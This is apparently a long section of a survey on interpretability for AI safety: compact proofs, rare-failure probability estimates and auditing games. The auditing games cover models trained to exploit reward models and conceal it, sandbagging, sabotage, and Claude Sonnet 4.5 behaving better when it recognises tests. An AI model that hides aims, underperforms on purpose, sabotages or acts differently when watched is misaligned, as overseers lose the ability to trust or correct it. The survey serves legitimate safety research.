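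Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task small enough to check both ways. The task is to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers on it from different random starting points. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

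There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy. This counts as a proof and requires no understanding of the model, but the number of operations grows exponentially with the length of the input. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

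Gross and colleagues found that the models work in two steps. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number, because raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies the number it attends to into the output. The last number in the input also has a very small effect on the output that bypasses the head.

Their first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. For the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the simplified versions keep the largest number and the last number, and fill the other places using at most one further number from the input, as in 12, 50, 12, 30 or 7, 50, 7, 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on all the simplified versions, it must be right on the original, because the original's scores are a mixture of theirs. They also assumed the worst possible order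 for the numbers, which left far fewer cases to check. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

A still shorter proof uses the finding that small numbers receive little attention whatever the last number is. This allows the proof to put many inputs into one group and assume the worst about the whole group. The table gives average results for several versions.

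| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Grouped inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Grouped inputs, without splitting off averages | 2²¹ | 34.9 |
| Grouped inputs, attention approximated | 2²² | 67.5 |
| Same, with a cruder error bound | 2²² | 28.4 |
| Direct route approximated, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003 |

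The third and fourth rows show how much a little knowledge of the model can help. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the proof needs its lowest possible value. Minimising the parts separately is quick, but it lets y take one value in f and a different one in g, which can't happen in the model. If researchers know that g depends mostly on y, they can move its average over z into the first part:

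$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\;\ge\;\min_{x,y}\,\big[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big]+\min_{y,z}\,\big[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big].$$

The second minimum now covers only a small remainder, so little is lost by treating it separately. This change alone doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

A proof also tests an explanation more severely than most experiments do, because it must allow for everything the explanation leaves out taking the value that harms the model most. In proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in their explanation. The relationship was only moderate even for the type of proof where it was clearest (R² = 0.41). But it suggests that the tightness of a bound could measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, since an explanation that merely sounds plausible would produce a loose bound.

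### Noise, averages and the worst input

Assuming the worst about everything unexplained also makes short proofs weak. In these models, the main attention pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the others causes little error in practice. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the most harmful way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the resulting accuracy guarantee worthless.

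The real errors mostly cancel, much as random perturbations did in the toy networks with superposition. A proof can't assume this cancellation without showing why it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. If they are right, better interpretability will not fully solve the problem, because the noise has no structure to discover. They suggest giving up worst-case assumptions about the noise and settling for estimates of its typical effect.

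Even the good bounds are on average accuracy, with every input equally likely, rather than on the worst input. The models get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong on average, so no valid proof could show that a typical model gets the worst input right. According to the explanation, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about seven, which could cause some of the errors on the roughly 2,400 inputs made up entirely of such numbers.

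The proof from simplified inputs comes closer to a worst-case guarantee because it certifies inputs individually. But it leaves nearly 800,000 inputs uncertified, although the models answer most of them correctly. That is far too many to rule out rare catastrophes. To show that a model fails on at most one input in ten million, a proof has to guarantee at least 99.99999% accuracy, so it can't lose even a hundredth of a percentage point to noise.

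### Larger models

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error in the reconstruction at layer l, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

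where Kₗ is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error and τₗ is the new error from describing the layer's computation in terms of features. The trouble is that the amplification multiplies. If each of 32 layers could at most double an error, the bound would allow the first layer's error to grow more than four billion times, however little it grew in practice.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got useful bounds within single MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately after attention, but not for the whole model.

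Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, a penalised crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when the researchers removed all but the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So training can make explanations better suited to proofs, as Ladner and Althoff also found. But even with all its features, the crosscoder recovered only 13% of the performance of the last MLP layer, which limits what any proof based on it can show.

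The largest complete language models with useful bounds in this line of work are therefore toy transformers with thousands of weights, trained on artificial tasks. Methods that cover only a small region around one input can handle more complicated models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention for every perturbation in such a region, for instance that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same. Like Ladner and Althoff's certificates, these proofs cover a model's internals only near chosen inputs, and a dangerous prompt may be nowhere near them.

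### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A developer who can't prove that a failure never happens might still want to know how often it happens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each model and kind of prompt, they chose 256 tokens, each of which was the model's top-ranked output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They measured the true frequencies by running 4.3 billion prompts, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

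On this budget, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the output's true probability is one in ten million or 10⁻²⁰.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output common, and then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution, M(x) the model's output on prompt x and t the target token,

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

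Suppose the model produces the target only when two particular tokens open the prompt, and each independently appears in its position once in 3,000 prompts. The true probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. If researchers instead insert each token half the time, a quarter of their prompts produce the target. Each token now appears 1,500 times as often as it normally would, so they weight each success by (1/1,500)², or about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying that weight by a quarter gives the true probability.

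The difficulty is finding a good q. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. Another repeatedly changes one token in a prompt, using a technique from automated jailbreak searches, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. If the search never finds a prompt that triggers the output, the estimate is zero. Importance sampling therefore fails in the same cases as adversarial training, where the model can fail but nobody can find an example.

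Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of a prompt that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton's main version records the activations just before the output on ordinary prompts, and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It assumes that the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activation vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. If the output requires an unusual first part and an unusual remainder, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the method can estimate a probability of one in 100 million even if the two never occur together in the sample.

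Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the model's scores. That simpler method hardly improved on guessing the same probability for every token. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately worked better on smaller models, while the one that changes one token at a time worked better on larger models, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

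The best methods in this ranking use search, not an understanding of the model. They need access to gradients, but nobody has to know what any feature means. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation partly because search can't work at all in some cases. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone who knows how the function behaves can treat the output as random and calculate the probability of that hash.

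Their other reason concerns training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate comes from prompts that trigger the output. Activation extrapolation could let a developer train against a failure that no search has found, much as latent adversarial training tries to do.

The experiments differ greatly from real failures. The tokens in each prompt were independent of one another, and each behaviour tested was a single output token, which a developer could simply filter out. The measured frequencies of the rarest outputs are also rough, because a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

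### Better estimates and the cost of error

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Wu and Hilton did this partly because their loss function is undefined when an estimate is zero, but a developer who needed the estimates wouldn't have the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

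They also questioned the assumption that the two parts of an activation vector are independent. Wu and Hilton's way of splitting the vectors ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, so extreme values may still tend to occur together or apart. In practice, the method tended to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes new variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method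 could do better because its errors were overestimates.

Neither method gives a bound, though a developer checking for catastrophes might sensibly prefer the one that overestimates. The new method draws its variations from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Such a fit is least reliable in the extremes, where rare failures occur, so an estimate can be far too low without any sign of error.

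### Forecasts that ignore the internals

Jones and colleagues' forecasts need no access to activations and work on commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The straight line that the researchers fit to the riskiest test queries reflects the tendency of −log p to shrink by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold, where p is the highest probability of a bad answer among n queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance has shrunk in size by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore use 1,000 queries that all seemed safe to foresee a serious risk.

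Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest risk for dangerous chemical and biological information were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average across all the settings they tried. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ones, was off by 2.4 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. They also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before users talk to it). When none of the tested system prompts had made the model prefer the misaligned choice, their forecasts of how often one would were off by about one order of magnitude on average. These were multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently when acting freely.

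Nobody has compared these forecasts with white-box estimates on the same model and behaviour, and the two measure somewhat different things. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a prompt makes the model certain to produce an output, whereas Jones and colleagues use the chance that each prompt produces it when the model samples its answers. The black-box method is much closer to practical use because it handles real behaviours in large models, while the white-box methods have only predicted single tokens in models with at most four layers.

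The weak point of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method is its assumption that risk rises smoothly. A model with a hidden backdoor might have almost no chance of misbehaving on any query without the trigger, so the riskiest test queries would provide no information about queries that contain it. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Understanding a model's internals could help most with a backdoor, because the mechanism is present in the weights before anyone uses the trigger. However, no white-box estimation method has yet been shown to detect one.

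### Reading probabilities from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since returned to simpler networks with a more ambitious aim, which it sets out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

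This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. An attacker would look for prompts that make them occur together.

ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same computing power. The algorithm has to work from the network's structure and may not simply generalise from examples. The explanation would be in a formal language, and people might find it as incomprehensible as the network itself. If ARC succeeds, developers could get trustworthy estimates of rare failures even if nobody understands the model, so such estimates would not require interpretability in the usual sense.

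In May 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported the Alignment Research Center's first clear success. MLPs here are plain layered networks without attention. The algorithm starts from the statistics of random inputs, such as their means and variances, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, where its error was in some cases under 30% for probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computing power.

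These networks have random, untrained weights. The algorithm works because their activations are close to normally distributed, so it only has to track small deviations. Training can create much more complicated patterns, and the current algorithm may miss important ones. ARC wants to solve this by updating an explanation alongside the weights at every training step. It also ran a public contest to improve the estimates on random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed in October 2026.

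In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can yet use the mechanisms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to predict how often it solves simple random mathematics problems, although running the model gives the answer easily. ARC's plan assumes that good explanations of neural networks exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. The director thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds, and puts the overall chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%.

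### A proposal from physics

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues propose a different way to deal with the unexplained detail that spoiled the short proofs. They borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. A physicist studying a magnet can replace small blocks of atoms with their averages, adjust the equations to match, and repeat. With each step, some quantities matter more and others matter less. In suitable systems, the physicist can then show that the discarded details hardly affect large-scale behaviour.

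Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same for neural networks. Researchers would reduce a model to a smaller set of important features and prove a limit on what the rest can do. If X is some behaviour they care about, h the model's internal state and S the set of changes confined to the discarded details, the guarantee would have the form

$$|X(h+\delta)-X(h)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \delta\in S.$$

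A proof that the unexamined features together could not change a model's behaviour by more than ε would address the main weakness of incomplete explanations. An auditor could then leave millions of features unexamined.

The proposal contains no such proof, and researchers would have to solve several problems to produce a convincing one. They would first need to find a measure of scale that matches how the model organises information. In physics, distance and energy are natural measures of scale, but a language model might organise information by length of text, by layer or in some way nobody has thought of. Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to find the right measure by experiment.

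They would then have to show that the discarded details have little influence, not just that they vary little. One of the candidate methods ranks directions by how much activations vary along them and drops the lowest. Suppose activations typically vary by only 0.01 along some direction, but later layers multiply that variation by 100. The direction changes the result by about 1 on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who can move the activation by 1 along it changes the result by 100. The ranking would also discard features that are active on only one prompt in ten million, because they have almost no variance, and a worst-case guarantee most needs to cover such features.

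Adversarial examples show that this worry is not just theoretical, since tiny changes to fine detail can flip an ordinary image classifier's answer. Any proof of separation between scales would have to exclude such changes from S or fail for those classifiers. Greenspan and colleagues recognise a related danger from what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink as the description becomes coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.

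Finally, the limit would have to hold for trained language models and be small enough to be useful. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic limit is more achievable than a strict one, but it would be only as reliable as its assumptions about which inputs will occur. They plan to start with a toy model whose data have a known hierarchy, then build a general tool for real networks. They expect the first rigorous results to come from toy models under restricted conditions, and say guarantees may be weaker in realistic ones. Applying the method to Gross and colleagues' small transformers would be a useful early test, because those models can be run on every input to measure the true effect of the discarded detail.

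## Searching for a planted hidden objective

The proofs and probability estimates above concern failures that someone specified in advance, such as a wrong answer or a particular output token. A developer releasing a model may not know which failure to look for. The prediction claim would matter most in that situation, if people could find a harmful aim inside a model that behaves well in ordinary tests.

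Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

### A model trained to please its scorer

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model is a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic mistakes. A chatbot can earn high scores in training by exploiting those mistakes, which is partly why commercial chatbots flatter users.

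In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how Marks and colleagues trained their model in three stages, and repeat the process on Llama 3.3 70B with some changes. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, for instance that they favour answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit these biases, and finally not to admit its aim under questioning. This concealment was part of the aim, because one of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge such flaws.

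Both teams left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about these five but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. In the replication, training on the other biases made the model exploit these five more often too. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

### What the audits found

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. This is encouraging, but all four teams studied the same model, so the result doesn't show how many other hidden objectives they would have found.

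It is hard to say how much the sparse autoencoder added, because questioning the model could also expose its aim. Training had taught the model to conceal the aim when answering as the assistant, but not when writing other text. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it continued a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample. The autoencoder also had an advantage, because Marks and colleagues had trained it on the synthetic documents, which describe the biases openly.

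The replication shows the difference between the two methods more clearly. After the third stage of training, both sampling tricks almost completely failed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the model with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One of the 20 most active latents at the start of the assistant's answers also activated wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It responded to the documents that described the biases too. So the autoencoder still showed a trace of the aim after the sampling tricks had almost stopped revealing it.

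A blind auditor might well have overlooked this trace. In the original Llama model, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not suggest a hidden objective. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found the trace, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave an agent the original audit, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on its first idea, and when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that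 both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to finding the objective. This is the best evidence that looking inside this model helped, although the researchers had used the same audit to develop the agent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a tool for outside auditors, who may not have the training data. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Agents with this tool could sometimes find the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model without its training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at only 12% to 15%, though that is four to five times the baseline rate. According to *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, researchers missed a planted aim of pleasing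 reward models because they applied the tool to a poorly chosen layer.

### Asking a second model about the activations

An autoencoder gives auditors long lists of latents to read. With an activation oracle, they can ask a question in ordinary language instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector, followed by a question. If v is the vector and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder in an early layer, the method replaces h with

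$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This scales v to the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage from its activations. None of the training activations came from models with planted secrets.

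The researchers then tested the oracles on models that another team had trained to keep secrets. One group played a word game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed hidden instructions written in code, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method, which had the model complete a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

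*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such tools are hard to evaluate because an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could learn as much by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this by training models on facts about 100 fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. The trained oracles therefore recovered some information that was only in the weights, though not reliably.

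Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached its answer. Like a linear probe, it may help people detect a problem without helping them understand the model.

### Giving the tools to an investigating agent

*AuditBench* tests whether such tools help an agent find 14 planted flaws, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each flaw into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. Without this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and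 those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to the team's blog post.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table gives the reported average success rates across all 56 models.

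| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Continuing a supplied start to an answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

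The three best tools are all black-box. In each, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Without this help, the same techniques worked no better than chatting.

White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these, five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered that average because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. The published figures imply that the other four averaged about 51%. On models that had learned from conversations, the tools changed the average by less than a percentage point, and after the stronger training against confessing they made the agent slightly less successful.

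Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which had a planted bias against AI regulation. This model had active latents for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with the autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

No white-box tool helped the agent investigate a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The autoencoder and oracle tools read activations on 50 general prompts, where a behaviour that depends on a particular user may leave little trace. The agent did much better when it had the model write users' messages, because some of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. It then tested how the model treated such users and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.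 This matters for worst-case behaviour because the agent still had to find the right input, even with access to the model's internals.

A tool may produce good evidence and still not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the autoencoder showed latents for the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating. In other cases, agents ignored a useful tool or spent their time on false leads. More capable agents may use the evidence better, but a tool's success when tested alone is weak evidence that an audit will succeed.

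### False alarms and lost evidence

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so its success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a blind test of concealed ability. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the three harmless ones had odd but irrelevant habits. At first, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the odd habits also caused false alarms. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

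Auditing worked better in an easier test, where the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five. A human auditor then classified all five correctly within two hours, using only the models' behaviour.

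The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but it then averaged the scores over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. This hid the worst cases, much as averaging does in training. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

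### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that better tools are unlikely to make such audits highly reliable. Nanda had earlier accepted the common argument for interpretability that a deceptive model can easily fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda now thinks people who make this argument apply a double standard, because they take the weaknesses of behavioural tests seriously but overlook equally basic weaknesses in interpretability.

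Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they can't easily tell how much their tools miss. Part of the model may consist of a long tail of messy rules and special cases. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools fail. These problems affect a finding that a model has no hidden objective more than a finding that it has one, because ruling out a mechanism requires knowledge of the whole model.

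One commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A third doubted that 99.9% would be enough, because a reconstruction can carry information that its labels leave out, for instance in the exact strength of each latent.

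Another commenter thought auditors need only find out whether deception is rising or falling, because a model that is already close to sharing human aims will either help correct its remaining faults or hide them. This would make auditing easier, but it works only if there are no other possibilities and deception leaves a signal that auditors can measure. Results from *AuditBench* give some reason for doubt, since agents often had relevant evidence of the planted flaws and failed to recognise it.

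### How imperfect methods can still help

Nanda concludes that interpretability is worth having as one defence among several, because an imperfect method adds evidence if it catches some flaws that the others miss. Nanda made the same case to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, and praised linear probes as a boring technique that works.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the methods failing independently. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and that an audit would miss such an aim with probability m. If the audit never raises false alarms, a clean result changes the probability to

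$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}.$$

If the probability that a model has a hidden objective (p) is 10% before an audit, and the audit has a 50% chance of missing such an objective (m), a clean audit reduces the probability to 5.3%. Adding a second method that also misses half of these objectives, independently of the first, lowers m to 25%, and a clean result from both reduces the probability to 2.7%. If the second method misses exactly the same models as the first, the probability stays at 5.3%.

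The evidence on whether the methods fail independently is mixed. In *AuditBench*, agents with transcripts from the testing program did worse overall than agents that only chatted, but they were better at finding models that defer to users' mistakes, with 41 successes in 64 runs compared with 17. But on the hardest models, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points, so the methods tended to fail together. *AuditBench* added the tools one at a time, so its results don't show how much agents would find with a combination of them.

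Interpretability can also help researchers decide what to test, as it did with Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. In one of Anthropic's audits, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water, which confirmed the guess. But this helps only when someone can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

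### Planted flaws and unplanned ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with the originals. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the finetuning even when the models processed unrelated text. The researchers think ordinary training would leave weaker traces, because it mixes many kinds of data and aims. Mixing unrelated data into the finetuning may also weaken the traces.

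Comparing a model with an earlier version is also less useful when a flaw develops gradually throughout training, because no earlier version differs from the final one only in that flaw. The documents that researchers use to plant an aim give auditors another artificial advantage, because a model that learned by itself to exploit a reward model would probably have no training document explaining why it does so.

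In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it in writing, whereas a model that came to underperform by itself might reveal its plan. Researchers also train models with planted flaws not to confess, and a model whose flaw arose by accident may have had no such training.

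The results depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted flaw is. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, even though both had the same 14 behaviours.

This makes it hard for a developer to use a miss rate from planted flaws to decide whether to release a model. The best black-box tool found 86.6% of planted flaws in the easiest type of model. If the real model is like those, a clean audit lowers the developer's suspicion of a hidden aim from 10% to 1.5%. If the audit works only as well as the average tool did on the hardest type, the suspicion falls only to 8%. The developer can't tell which figure applies, because nobody knows which type a real hidden aim resembles.

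The number of tests is also too small for high confidence. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three saboteurs, but with so few tests, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that an audit detects at least 99.9% of hidden aims, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 independent flaws and find every one. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the ones they had thought to plant.

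## Interpretability in Anthropic's safety assessments of Claude, 2025 to 2026

Before a real release, nobody knows what an audit should find, unlike in experiments where researchers plant a flaw in the model. The model may also recognise the audit as a test and behave better. Anthropic faced both problems in September 2025, when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its system card for the model, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, was its first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network.

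### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which nobody had expected. The model might have become safer or better at noticing tests. Either change would produce this score, so more tests of the same kind could not show which had happened.

Anthropic's researchers looked at how Claude Sonnet 4.5's features changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. The same features were active when the model read a series of emails written to trick it into blackmail. The researchers then used steering to test whether these features affected its behaviour.

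The best steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other to the effect that the model was talking to a real user. The researchers subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it ran.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions for concepts.

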